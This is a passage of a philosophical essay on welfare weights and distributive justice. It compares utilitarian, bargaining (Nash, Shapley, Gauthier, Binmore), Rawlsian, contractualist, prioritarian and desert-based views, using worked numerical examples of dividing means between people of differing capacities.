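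That is true only if the people with power also have a large capacity for happiness. If A's class is the stronger, it may be content with 2.53 units, although it could hope for up to 2.83. If B's class is the stronger, it has good reason to reject 0.63. Edgeworth described the powerful class as superior in "strength ability and capacity to co-operate", but none of these implies that its members get more happiness from wealth. So he had to rely on his unproved belief that various capacities rise together with evolution, which was also the basis of his defence of privilege.

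The remark also does not show that members of the stronger class deserve more because of their expectations. A contract that the strong would overturn may be useless, but that gives the weak a reason to be careful, not to think the terms fair.

### Who was supposed to arbitrate

Historians disagree about what Edgeworth meant by arbitration. As Baccini recounts, Philip Mirowski took it to mean that outsiders must impose the utilitarian settlement, perhaps through a body much like a government. John Creedy traced the idea to Jevons, who had recommended a third party for bargains the two sides could not settle alone.

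Baccini argues that the word had a different meaning in Victorian industrial relations. Anthony Mundella, a politician who set up a system for settling industrial disputes, used it for "open and friendly bargaining" between masters and men. Henry Crompton, whom Edgeworth cited, thought such bargaining needed a fixed rule. He suggested keeping the ratio of wages to prices from a period when both wages and profits had seemed satisfactory. Baccini also points to two reviews in which Edgeworth criticised Jevons for recommending conciliation without naming a principle for it.

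This evidence makes Baccini's reading more likely, since Edgeworth was asking what the terms should be, not who should announce them. But self-interest doesn't produce equal weights on either reading. An outside arbitrator needs a reason to count A and B equally, and the parties need a reason to accept the result. Baccini acknowledges that self-interested people will reject the utilitarian settlement if it leaves them worse off than having no contract. If B could get 0.8 units of happiness alone, B would reject a settlement that maximises the total but gives B only 0.63.

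Creedy also saw the passage about exchanging a gamble for a certainty as a forerunner of Harsanyi's choice under uncertainty. Baccini replies that it describes a way to end a negotiation, not a theory of distributive justice. The difference matters for the weights because Harsanyi's observer might turn out to be A or B, so A's happiness and B's are both possible outcomes for the observer. In Edgeworth's negotiation, A and B each know who they are and are uncertain only about the terms.

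### Winning and losing in the long run

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes another argument, which he found in Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* and 1897 article on taxation. The argument concerns people who expect to face a long series of collective decisions. If they maximise total utility every time, each of them will sometimes lose. But if gains and losses even out, each will probably end up better off than under any other rule, so self-interested people could agree to this rule in advance.

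The argument is sound if people change places often enough. Suppose A and B divide two units of means many times, and a coin toss decides each time which of them has the capacity of 2. If they always choose the division with the greatest total happiness, each averages 1.58 units of happiness, compared with 1.5 if they share the means equally and 1.26 if they equalize their happiness.

Rawls answered that society does not meet the conditions this argument needs. People would have to move between social positions at random and live long enough for their luck to even out, and no single decision could be allowed to have a large and lasting effect. He gave the example of a country that abolishes its tariffs on imported food so that industrial workers can eat more cheaply. The change may increase total utility but leave landowners permanently worse off relative to industry. Rawls concluded that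 the argument at best supports utility as a standard for lesser questions of policy.

The coin must also be fair. Suppose A will have the greater capacity nine times out of ten. A would then do best under a rule that gives a weight of 9 to whoever has the greater capacity and 1 to the other person, and B would do best under the reverse. They agree on equal weights only if each expects to have the greater capacity half the time. Harsanyi gave his observer equal chances because he thought morality required them. Here people's actual chances must be equal, and for most people they are not.

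### Nash's product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that doesn't require comparing A's happiness with B's. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) describes the problem as a set of utilities that the parties can reach by unanimous agreement, with everyone left at zero if they don't agree. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of utilities, which here gives A 2 and B 1.

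Maximizing the product of the two utilities has the advantage that the chosen agreement doesn't depend on the units. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) represents each agreement as the corner of a rectangle whose area is that product. Measuring A's utility in units half as large doubles the width of every rectangle, so the largest one remains the largest.

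We can derive the 2 and 1 without multiplying anything. If we record A's happiness in units twice as large, every figure for A is halved, and the frontier becomes a quarter of a circle on which A and B are in identical positions. Nash assumed as axioms that people in identical positions get the same (symmetry) and that they waste nothing (efficiency), so each gets 1, which for A is 2 in the original units. Most frontiers can't be made symmetrical by rescaling, so for these Nash needed a further axiom, that removing options the bargainers did not choose doesn't change their agreement.

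Nash's solution therefore gives A and B equal means, although A has twice B's capacity. Its supporting weight of 2 for B cancels out that difference, as the scaling in relative utilitarianism did. Total happiness is 3 instead of 3.16.

The shares depend on how much people fear a breakdown in bargaining. Nash, like Harsanyi, measured utility by people's choices between lotteries. If B's choices fitted a utility equal to the fourth root of means instead of the square root, B would be more cautious, and the solution would give A 1.33 units of means and B 0.67. B would get less only because B was less willing to risk losing the deal.

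The shares also depend on what happens without a deal. If A would have one unit of happiness anyway and B none, Nash's solution maximises (u_A − 1)u_B. A then gets 2.27 and B 0.85, and the supporting weights become about 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. The result is the same whether A's better fallback comes from careful saving or from stealing from B's family.

### Numbers for bargaining power

The weighted Nash solution allows one party to be stronger than the other. It raises each person's utility to a power before multiplying, and *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes such exponents as representing bargaining power. They differ from welfare weights, which multiply utilities in a sum. In the example, each person's share of the means is proportional to their exponent.

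If A has four times B's bargaining power, A gets 1.6 units of means and B gets 0.4. This division also gives the greatest total happiness, so counting everyone equally would lead to it too. Its supporting weights are 1 and 1 either way, so we can't tell from them whether A pushed B into it.

Bargaining power also has no single scale, so the effect of having twice as much power depends on the formula chosen. *Rational Bargaining* adds a version of relative utilitarianism in which each person's utility runs from 0 to 1 and is then weighted by their bargaining power. If A has twice B's power, this rule gives A 1.6 units of means, while the weighted Nash solution gives A 1.33.

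In the best-known model of haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two people take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which the more patient person has more bargaining power. This plausibly describes many bargains, but poverty can make people impatient, because someone with no savings cannot hold out for a better wage. The person who would gain more happiness from another pound may then get the smaller share, which is the opposite of what a utilitarian wants.

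### Shapley's search for weights

In a 1969 paper, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley treated the weights as unknowns rather than asking how much A and B ought to count. He looked for weights under which the same outcome both has the largest weighted sum and divides the weighted gains fairly. For two people who start from zero, dividing the weighted gains fairly means dividing them equally.

| Weights for A and B | Outcome with the largest weighted sum | Outcome with equal weighted utilities |
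|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.53 and 0.63 | 1.26 and 1.26 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.26 and 1.26 | 2.53 and 0.63 |

With weights of 1 and 1, maximising the sum gives A more happiness than B, so A has to give some up to reach equality. With weights of 1 and 4, maximising the sum gives A and B the same happiness, but B's counts for four times as much, so B has to give some up to make their weighted utilities equal. The two conditions agree only at weights of 1 and 2, where A's 2 units of happiness and B's 1 unit both count for 2.

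The outcome is also the Nash solution, and for two people this is not a coincidence. With weights of 1 and 2, A loses 0.02 for every 0.01 that B gains in a small move along the frontier, and each change is 1% of what that person has. When one person loses 1% for every 1% the other gains, no small move can increase the product.

*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) derives a related rule from bargaining problems whose frontier is a straight line. It assigns each of these problems a fair outcome that does not depend on the units of utility. For two people, that outcome is the midpoint of the line. The paper extends the rule to other problems by enclosing each in a triangle bounded by such a line. The line that touches A and B's frontier at 2 for A and 1 for B runs from 4 for A alone to 2 for B alone, and its midpoint is the point where it touches the frontier.

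Yaari's *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) re-examined theories of distributive justice under these four names. On A and B's frontier, Edgeworth's approach with welfare weights maximises the weighted sum of utilities. Rawls's concern for the worst off, applied to weighted utilities, maximises the smaller one, which makes the two equal. With Shapley's weights, both approaches lead to Nash's outcome.

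This agreement does not show that the original theories were compatible. A utilitarian who can measure happiness has fixed the weights at 1 and 1, and will not change them to 1 and 2 to satisfy an egalitarian. Shapley's method yields its weights only because he gave up a prior standard for comparing A with B. He also assumed that the weighted gains should be equal. If we instead required A's weighted gain to be four times B's, the matching weights would be 1 and 1, and the outcome would be the one with the greatest total.

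### Gauthier's objection to the greatest total

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that morality could come from rational bargaining, but he did not expect it to be utilitarian. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he supposes that each party first claims the most it could get and then concedes part of that claim. A's largest possible gain is 2.83 and B's is 1.41. To reach the greatest total, A must give up 11% of its claim and B must give up 55%. Gauthier thought that a rational bargainer in B's position would not agree to this when another settlement would make the largest concession smaller.

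Gauthier's principle is to make the largest proportional concession as small as possible. In the example, each person concedes 29%, which again gives A 2 and B 1. On less regular frontiers, Gauthier's principle and Nash's can give different results. Gauthier's percentages, like Nash's product, stay the same if we change the units of anyone's utility.

Gauthier also recognised that an agreement is only as good as its starting point. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will continue to serve them. Both sides would gain, because the masters would save the expense of coercion and the slaves would escape it. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep an agreement that made sense only because of it. Gauthier therefore adds a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage gained by making other people worse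 off.

If A's fallback of one unit came from stealing from B, the proviso removes it, and the settlement returns from 2.27 and 0.85 to 2 and 1. Gauthier defended the proviso as a condition of rational and stable cooperation, not as a moral principle added from outside. But masters who can coerce their slaves indefinitely don't need willing compliance, and it is hard to see why self-interest would lead them to accept the proviso. Requiring them to accept it anyway relies on a view about what they owe the slaves.

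The proviso does not help people who have nothing to bargain with. If A could have all the means without B's agreement, A would get 2.83 and have no reason to concede anything. B would get nothing, and the supporting weights would be 1 for A and 0 for B. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual advantage leaves out people who cannot contribute to it. A utilitarian would count B's happiness whether or not B had anything to offer.

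### Binmore's evolved weights

The economist Ken Binmore gave up trying to justify weights by pure reason. In *Natural Justice* (2005) and two earlier volumes, he argues that a society has many stable ways to share the benefits of living together, and that norms of fairness evolved because they let people settle on one without fighting. To apply such a norm, people need a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's. Binmore thinks that they pick up this standard from their culture, and that it reflects social status as well as need, effort and ability.

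These weights change slowly. If a norm gives some people less than they could get by bargaining openly, they have an incentive to press for a different standard, and successful ways of comparing people spread by imitation. Binmore argues that the weights eventually settle where the supposedly fair outcome is the one that Nash's solution predicts. The weights for A and B would settle at 1 and 2, where the outcome with the largest weighted sum also gives them equal weighted utilities. He accepts that the norm has by then lost its moral content, because it recommends what bargaining power would have produced without it.

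The norm can still make a difference when circumstances change before the weights do. Suppose A's capacity falls to 1, so that A and B are now alike, but they still compare themselves by the old weights of 1 and 2. Maximizing the weighted sum gives A 0.63 and B 1.26, while equalizing weighted utilities gives A 1.26 and B 0.63. An open bargain would give them 1 each. The old weights now favour one of them only because of history, and which one they favour depends on the rule. Binmore expects a society to equalize weighted gains, since nobody outside it can enforce a bargain that one side would rather break.

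Binmore's account may well explain why people in a particular society find a particular inequality fair. Edgeworth's readers might have felt that gentlemen's pleasures mattered more because gentlemen had long been able to insist on it. But this explanation gives a labourer no reason to agree that the inequality is fair. If he had believed that the weights measured merit or need, he may even have less reason to agree after hearing it.

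### Strength as a reason and as a constraint

Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, had already used bargaining theory to divide benefits fairly in 1955. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in adjoining rooms, and each spoils the other's music. If they cannot agree, both may play at once. Matthew prefers that to silence, but Luke prefers silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose by threatening to play, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more evenings to play. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

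Rawls's objection is right about any account that uses the weights to defend the division. We can predict from Matthew's tolerance of noise that he will win, but it does not show that he gets more from an evening's music than Luke does, or that he has a better claim to it. If Luke bought earplugs, the weights would shift in his favour, even though each man would enjoy playing as much as before.

Binmore would reply that Rawls is asking for a standpoint outside society that nobody has. If so, nothing can justify a division in Rawls's sense, including these weights. A utilitarian doesn't have to accept this, because it can be true that an outcome contains more happiness regardless of who has the power to bring it about. Agreement also has some value for a utilitarian, because people who consent to a settlement are less likely to strike or rebel, and they often know better than an official what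 would make them happy.

These benefits count as happiness in the utilitarian sum and leave the welfare weights at 1. Power can also limit which outcomes are possible. Suppose again that B could get 0.8 units of happiness alone. A utilitarian who needs B's consent will give B 0.8 and A 2.33, the largest total that B would accept. The supporting weights at that point are about 1 for A and 1.37 for B. B's weight is higher only because B won't cooperate for less than 0.8, but someone who read the weights off the frontier would wrongly conclude that the utilitarian cares more about B.

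## The objection that capacity-based shares are unjust, and the utilitarian replies

Edgeworth's rule gives less to anyone who gains less happiness from means, even if the cause is a disability. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagined a disabled person who gets half as much happiness from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian who divides a fixed income between them gives the disabled person the smaller part, so that person has less income and also gets less happiness from any given income. Edgeworth had accepted this consequence, but Sen thought it was a reason to reject the theory.

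### Three ways to divide twelve units

Suppose A, the pleasure wizard, has a capacity of 1 and B, who is disabled, has a capacity of 0.5. A's capacity is again twice B's, so the total is still greatest when A gets eight units and B gets four.

| Division between A and B | A's happiness | B's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 (greatest total) | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 6 and 6 (equal means) | 1.79 | 0.90 | 2.69 |
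| 3 and 9 (equal happiness) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

Dividing the means equally lowers the total by less than 0.1, while equalizing happiness lowers it by nearly 0.6. So someone can think four units are too few for B without thinking B should get nine.

Sen did not recommend equal happiness either. A rule that always puts the worst-off person first ranks happiness levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 4 and 1, and also above levels of 10 and 1, regardless of how much the better-off person loses. The ranking also stays the same however many people lose. The rule gives nothing extra to a disabled person who is as happy as everyone else, perhaps because of a sunny temperament. Sen thought that such a person still has a claim to help, and proposed that we compare what people are able to do, such as move about, as well as how they feel.

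Sen (1974) states the objection as an axiom in *Rawls versus Bentham*. If one person is worse off than another whenever they have the same income, the best division must not give the first person less income. This Weak Equity Axiom rules out eight and four but allows both of the other divisions. A 1973 version required the worse-off person to get more, which would also rule out six each.

Sen's proof that utilitarianism violates the axiom uses the same reasoning as Edgeworth's rule. If B's welfare is always half of A's at the same income, B also gains half as much from the next pound, so maximizing total welfare requires giving A more income. The proof assumes that welfare is always positive. If A's welfare were negative at some income, B's would be only half as negative, and B would be better off than A at that income.

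The axiom can require A to lose far more happiness than B gains. If B's capacity is 0.01 and each person is guaranteed one unit, total happiness is greatest when A gets eleven units and B gets one. The axiom requires giving B at least six, and A's resulting loss of 0.61 units of happiness is about 34 times B's gain of 0.018. Sen later called the axiom "unnecessarily demanding" and credited a critique by Griffin. To reject utilitarianism, we only have to give some weight to B's being worse off, alongside A's larger gain. Giving A seven units and B five, for example, violates both the utilitarian rule and the axiom.

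Sen's axiom depends on whether A or B is worse off, which the utilitarian sum leaves out. A utilitarian compares A's gains with B's losses, and those facts alone can't show who is worse off. Even a utilitarian who knew would have no reason to change the shares. Sen therefore needs a theory of justice to object to giving B four units, although Edgeworth can assign them without one.

### Disabilities that make means more useful

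Utilitarians usually reply that most disabilities are unlike B's. Someone who cannot walk may be less happy than other people at the same income and still gain more from the next thousand pounds, because it pays for a wheelchair or a ramp. Suppose A's happiness is ln y and B's is 2 ln y − 3, where y is each person's share. With equal shares of the twelve units, B is less happy than A, but another unit would add twice as much to B's happiness, so B should get eight units and A four. B's happiness is then 1.16 and A's is 1.39, so B is still slightly worse off with twice the means.

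A person can be less happy in total without gaining less from each increment, as Edgeworth and Sen both accept. Sen claims only that nothing guarantees this, and that a utilitarian must make B's situation worse when B is less happy and also gains less from each increment. Severe depression, for example, can leave someone both unhappy and unable to enjoy what money buys. The reply therefore applies to many real disabilities, but not to the case Sen described.

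In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) defends the smaller share even then. Leaving incentives aside, Ng approves of the slogan "to each according to his needs" and points out that it is already incompatible with equal shares. If four hours of work tire a weak man, a stronger man should work longer. By the same reasoning, Ng argues, if extra resources would hardly help the worst-off child in a family, the other children should have them.

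In Ng's example, a mother has five children. She can take the worst-off child to a mountain resort, which leaves the children with welfare levels of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9, or stay at home, where the levels are 900, 900, 900, 900 and 8. Maximising the worst-off child's welfare would mean going to the resort, and Ng says that no sane mother would go. This is a convincing case against absolute priority for the worst off, but Sen also rejects absolute priority. A mother who gave the worst-off child's welfare ten times the usual weight would still stay at home, so the example doesn't show that the child's welfare should get only the usual weight.

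Some utilitarians instead question the intuition that unequal happiness is bad. In *The Equality Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) compare a thousand people who all have a well-being of 45 with a population of the same size in which half are at 80 and half at 20. The second has more total well-being (50,000 against 45,000), yet many people prefer the first. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks we have such preferences because we are used to counting things, not the quality of experiences. An extra pound matters less to someone rich, so we assume that an extra unit of well-being matters less to someone happy, although diminishing returns are already included in the measure of well-being. Ng had earlier called this kind of double discounting "utility illusion".

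To correct for this, MacAskill and his co-authors translate the choice into money. Everyone gets $13,500 in the equal population, while half get $10,000 and half $50,000 in the unequal one. They no longer find it obvious that equality is better. They may be right about abstract units of well-being, but their explanation applies less well to Sen's example, which is about two people and an income. We do not need a clear idea of a unit of well-being to object that B is less happy and also poorer. People may still misjudge the example because they find it hard to believe that money would help a disabled person less. If they imagine the wheelchair user when they object to B's four units, a utilitarian agrees with them about that person.

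### The utility monster

Sen's case concerns someone with an unusually low capacity, whereas the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" with an enormously high one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gains far more happiness from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it, so utilitarianism seems to require them all to be sacrificed "in the monster's maw".

Suppose A is a monster with a capacity of 1,000 and B is an ordinary person with a capacity of 1. Total happiness is greatest when B gets about 0.012 of the twelve units. Edgeworth thought that no amount of refined pleasure could outweigh near-starvation, and in this example B's misery does grow without limit as B's share shrinks. But raising B's share to one whole unit would raise B's happiness by only 4.4 and lower the monster's by 86. Edgeworth's protection for the starving therefore depended on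 a limit to how much anyone can enjoy, which human beings have but Nozick's monster does not.

Derek Parfit, whom Barabo quotes, replied that we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way". The gap between its life and ours would be like the gap between ours and an oyster's. If so, our reaction is weak evidence, because we are probably picturing a greedy person who enjoys things somewhat more than we do. Barabo notes that we may still have to consider such beings in theory. That is right, because a principle that gives the monster everything does so whether or not we can picture its life.

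Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* changes the monster's starting point. In the first case, a being in immense agony would get 1,000 units of relief from a resource worth one unit to a person, and most of us would give it the resource. In the second, the same being is already in bliss and would gain the same 1,000 units, and giving up the resource seems much less attractive. The monster is equally efficient in both cases, so its capacity alone cannot be what bothers us. In a blog post, *Num Nums* (2021), Chappell suggests that we care more about benefits to those who are badly off.

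This weakens Nozick's objection to adding up gains and losses across people, but it doesn't justify a simple sum. If the intuitions about agony and bliss are both right, a unit of happiness matters less when it goes to someone who is already very happy, which utilitarians deny. They would have to keep the intuition about agony and dismiss the one about bliss as a case of Greene's confusion.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious machines could one day resemble Nozick's monster, because they might need few resources, think much faster than people, and feel more intense pleasures. They distinguish "super-beneficiaries", which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being (a very large k in the notation used here), from "super-patients", which have superhuman moral status (a very large a). A simple utilitarian would transfer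 everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once people were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that leaves 0.01% of resources to humans. They estimate that it would be about 99.99% as good as the outcome a simple utilitarian would choose and, given how rich such a world would be, at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. They defend it as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, not as the outcome with the most welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they conflate one mind that outweighs a human being with many minds that do so together. The objection is fair, because a billion minds with ordinary capacities would outweigh a human being only through their number.

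### Separate people

Rawls thought that utilitarians mistakenly treat society like a single person. Someone who visits the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person suffers and benefits. But when B gives up two units so that A can have eight, B suffers and A benefits. Rawls concluded in *A Theory of Justice* that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

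In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) compare people in a utilitarian sum to individual petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption. The analyst needs to know how much is in each tank only to find the total. The comparison fits the version of utilitarianism that Kymlicka described as treating people as places where happiness occurs, and fits less well the version he described as based on equal consideration.

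In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell considers a rescuer who must choose which of two people to save and is as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. The rescuer seems to overlook that each person matters in their own right. Chappell replies that a utilitarian can value each person separately instead of valuing only the total, and so could regret B's loss while thinking that A's gain outweighs it. This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable. But B still gets four units, and Rawls objected to the shares as well as the attitude behind them.

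### What people would choose without knowing their capacity

To find fair shares, Rawls asked what principles people would agree to in an "original position", where nobody knows their own class, talents or aims in life. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, they have no probabilities to use, and Rawls thought they would make sure the worst position they might end up in was acceptable.

Rawls also has the parties judge positions by primary goods, which are things every rational person supposedly wants, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Equal basic liberties come first, and inequalities of income are then just only if they benefit the people with the least. Rawls called this rule about inequalities the difference principle.

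The difference principle gives A and B six units each, because it ignores their capacities for happiness. It would allow A eight units if paying A that much made A produce enough for B to have seven. B's gain, not how much A enjoys the money, would make the inequality just.

People in an original position could choose any of the three divisions in the table. If they had an equal chance of being A or B and wanted the most happiness on average, they would choose eight and four, which gives 1.39 units, compared with 1.34 from equal means and 1.10 from equal happiness. If they wanted the worst-off person to be as happy as possible, they would choose three and nine. They would choose six each only if they compared shares of primary goods. Ignorance about who they are therefore doesn't determine what they choose, and Rawls had to add views about which risks are reasonable and which advantages count.

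Ng thinks Rawls added the wrong assumptions. He argues that it can be rational to be cautious with money, because each extra pound brings less welfare, but that it makes no sense to accept less welfare on average if welfare is what we ultimately want. Rawls could reply that people in the original position cannot calculate an average because they don't know the chances. But this is true only because Rawls designed the original position that way, to exclude reasons he considered unfair.

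Judging advantage by primary goods also gives B no help with the disability. According to Sen, Rawls worried that hard cases would distract us by arousing pity for people whose lives are distant from ours. Sen answers that people's needs routinely differ with their health, climate, work and even body size. He finds an element of "fetishism" in judging advantage by goods alone, since goods matter because of what they do for people. This criticism favours utilitarians when a wheelchair would bring B more happiness than the same money would bring A, because they then have a reason to pay for it and the difference principle by itself gives none. Rawls avoids Edgeworth's aristocracy by ignoring capacity altogether, so he also ignores the differences in capacity that give some people a stronger claim to help.

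### Objections that nobody can reasonably make

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replaced the original position with a test that lets people know who they are. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), he proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Under this test, we compare the objections that individuals would have to each rule, and we may not add up many people's small objections to outweigh one person's serious objection.

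In an example from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. If each viewer would lose 0.001 units of happiness and Jones would avoid losing 1,000, a utilitarian would leave him there if more than a million people were watching. Scanlon would rescue him however many were watching, because no viewer has an objection that compares with his. Utilitarians can answer that small losses to many people matter in other decisions, such as when we build roads that save everyone a few minutes, although we expect a few people to die on them.

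The test is less useful to B. If the division changes from six units each to eight for A and four for B, B loses about 0.2 units of happiness. If it changes back, A loses about 0.3. With only two people, comparing the size of their losses leads to the utilitarian division, since whoever would lose more has the stronger objection. B has the stronger objection only if being worse off than A also counts. Scanlon allows it to count, but he gives no formula for how much. Whether B can "reasonably" reject eight and four therefore depends on a prior judgement about fairness, which the facts about happiness do not supply.

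Scanlon had also questioned whether strong desires create strong claims. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), he described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argued that the man's claim to help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to help with getting enough food would be. The monument might come first if we considered only how much satisfaction each kind of help would bring. But Scanlon thinks we use more objective standards, under which food is more urgent whatever the man prefers. A utilitarian who defines utility as happiness can partly agree, because people do not always enjoy what they want most. They would still disagree with Scanlon if the monument would make the man happier than the food would.

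### Expensive tastes

The function 2 ln y − 3, which described a wheelchair user, could also describe someone who has cultivated a taste for champagne. That person is miserable on a modest income and gains a great deal from each increase. A utilitarian would give either person eight of the twelve units, and someone who equalized happiness would give either one slightly more, 8.4.

In the first part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately develops expensive tastes after society has made everyone equally happy. To keep Louis as happy as the others, society would have to give him more, which Dworkin thought unfair to people with modest tastes. Dworkin directed the example at equal welfare, but it also applies to utilitarianism when a new taste increases the happiness Louis gains from another pound, because utilitarians would then give him more. They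 would give him less if the taste only made him harder to please.

Rawls and Dworkin both hold people responsible for their ambitions and tastes. Dworkin treats a disability differently, as a lack of personal resources that can justify compensation. Under this distinction, two people can have different claims even if their happiness depends on their means in exactly the same way. The distinction is therefore a view about what people are owed, and no utilitarian could derive it from how happiness depends on means. Utilitarians can, however, justify a similar policy by its effects. If society pays for champagne, more people will acquire a taste for it, while paying for wheelchairs hardly encourages anyone to become disabled.

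Ng uses this kind of reply against another of Dworkin's examples, in which people are extremely disappointed that there is no life on Mars. Compensating them would invite claims that nobody could verify. Their disappointment also doesn't make extra money more useful to them, whereas losing an income would. If compensation would increase welfare even after we had counted every effect, Ng sees "no absurdity" in paying it. Dworkin would still object, so he and Ng disagree about principle, although these effects explain why they usually agree about policy.

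Dworkin's own proposal is to use taxes to pay disabled people the amount of insurance people would buy if they had equal money and faced the same risk of becoming disabled. The economist John Roemer pointed out in 1985 that this can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose the buyers each have an equal chance of becoming A or B, with capacities of 1 and 0.5, and want the greatest expected happiness. They would choose to have eight units as A and four as B, because money does more for them as A. The insurance market then reproduces Edgeworth's division. B gets more only if the buyers also care about how badly off they might become, or if Dworkin limits what they may do with their policies.

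### Extra weight for the badly off

Prioritarianism, which Parfit set out in *Equality and Priority* (1997), is the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. A prioritarian adds up g(u) instead of u, where u is a person's happiness and g is a function that rises more and more slowly as u increases. If g is the square root, a small gain in happiness counts half as much for someone with four units of happiness as for someone with one. A person's weight therefore changes as their life gets better or worse.

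This is different from giving B a permanent welfare weight of 2. If a cure raised B's capacity from 0.5 to 1, every prioritarian would give A and B six units each, but B would get eight under the permanent weight. Prioritarians also see nothing good in making A worse off when B gains nothing, whereas people who value equality for its own sake have to see some good in it.

The division of the twelve units depends on the curve:

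| Value of a person's happiness u | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| u (utilitarian) | 8 | 4 |
| √u | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| ln u | 6 | 6 |
| −1/u | 5.0 | 7.0 |

As the priority given to the worse off grows without limit, the shares approach three for A and nine for B, which would make them equally happy. A mild prioritarian still gives B less than A, which breaks Sen's axiom. The logarithm gives them equal means because it turns B's lower capacity into a fixed deduction that does not affect the best division.

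Prioritarianism keeps Bentham's anonymity but not his proportionality, so it is a rival to utilitarianism even though both add up a number for each person. Someone who accepted only that more happiness is better could not choose among the curves in the table and would have no reason to depart from its first row. This is true even though prioritarians may describe their view as one about which outcomes are better and deny that it is about what anyone is owed.

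A case with just one person suggests that the extra weight comes from justice. Suppose B can have either 1.5 units of happiness for certain or a coin toss that gives four units or none. Nobody else is affected. The toss gives B more happiness on average, two units. But a prioritarian who values each outcome by its square root and averages the results gives the toss a value of 1 and the certain outcome 1.22, and so prefers the certain outcome. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that this preference is a mistake, because extra concern for the badly off makes sense when different people have competing claims, but not when the choice is between possible outcomes for one person. If they are right, the extra weight reflects what B can fairly claim against A.

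### Extra weight for the deserving

Bentham thought that even a criminal's pleasure in a crime was good in itself, and bad only because of the suffering it caused. Fred Feldman rejected this in *Adjusting Utility for Justice* (1995). He proposed that pleasure is more valuable when the person feeling it deserves it and less valuable when they don't, and that pain is worse when it happens to someone who deserves pleasure. On his view, we should bring about the outcome with the greatest value after these adjustments.

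If A had cheated other people and each unit of A's happiness counted for half, A's capacity of 1 would affect the division as much as B's 0.5, and each would get six units. The division would be the same if B were especially deserving and B's happiness counted double. Feldman also thought that people who have received less than their fair share may deserve more. A lifelong disability could therefore increase B's weight, but only after someone had decided what B's fair share was.

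Feldman is still a consequentialist, since he judges acts by the value of their outcomes, but he is no longer a classical utilitarian, because he holds that this value depends on desert as well as on the amount of happiness. He openly made justice part of what consequentialists maximise in order to answer the objection that they ignore it.

Feldman's welfare weights can be unequal in the way Spencer's patrician wanted. The patrician need only claim that he deserves his happiness more than a plebeian does, and Feldman's formula will give him the larger weight. To reject this claim, Feldman needs an account of desert that excludes noble birth as a basis for it, and neither the formula nor the amount of happiness at stake provides one.

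## Weights read off from markets and public policy

If Spencer's patrician cannot show that he deserves a larger weight, he may reply that society already gives him one. He owns more than a plebeian, and economists can calculate the weights at which the existing distribution maximizes the weighted sum of welfare. They can calculate weights in the same way from the taxes he pays and the public projects he benefits from.

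### From ownership to weights

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the happiness they would gain from one more unit of income. These are the supporting weights of the point the market reaches on the utility frontier.

Suppose A has wealth of 9, B has wealth of 1, and both have utility ln y. Another unit of wealth adds happiness at a rate of 1/9 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are 9 and 1. With equal weights, the best division of the ten units would be five each, which would raise total happiness from 2.20 to 3.22.

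When people trade, the weights still depend on what each person owned beforehand. Suppose A and B have ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine between them, and each person's happiness is the logarithm of their bread plus the logarithm of their wine. A owns all the bread and eight bottles, and B owns two bottles. In a competitive market, A sells B one loaf for one bottle. A then has nine of each good and B has one of each, and Negishi's weights are 9 and 1. If A had instead owned all the bread and B all the wine, they would have exchanged five loaves for five bottles, and the weights would be 1 and 1. A and B have the same tastes and capacities in both cases, so the weights differ only because ownership does.

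Negishi used the weights to prove that a market equilibrium exists. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) describes how to find them by trial and error. If we guess weights of 1 and 1, A and B should each get five loaves and five bottles. At a price of 1 per item, each bundle costs 10, but A's property is worth 18 and B's is worth 2. B cannot afford the bundle, so we lower B's weight and try again until both people can pay for what they receive, which happens at weights of 9 and 1. Solving for the weights in this way does not commit anyone to the view that A's happiness matters more than B's.

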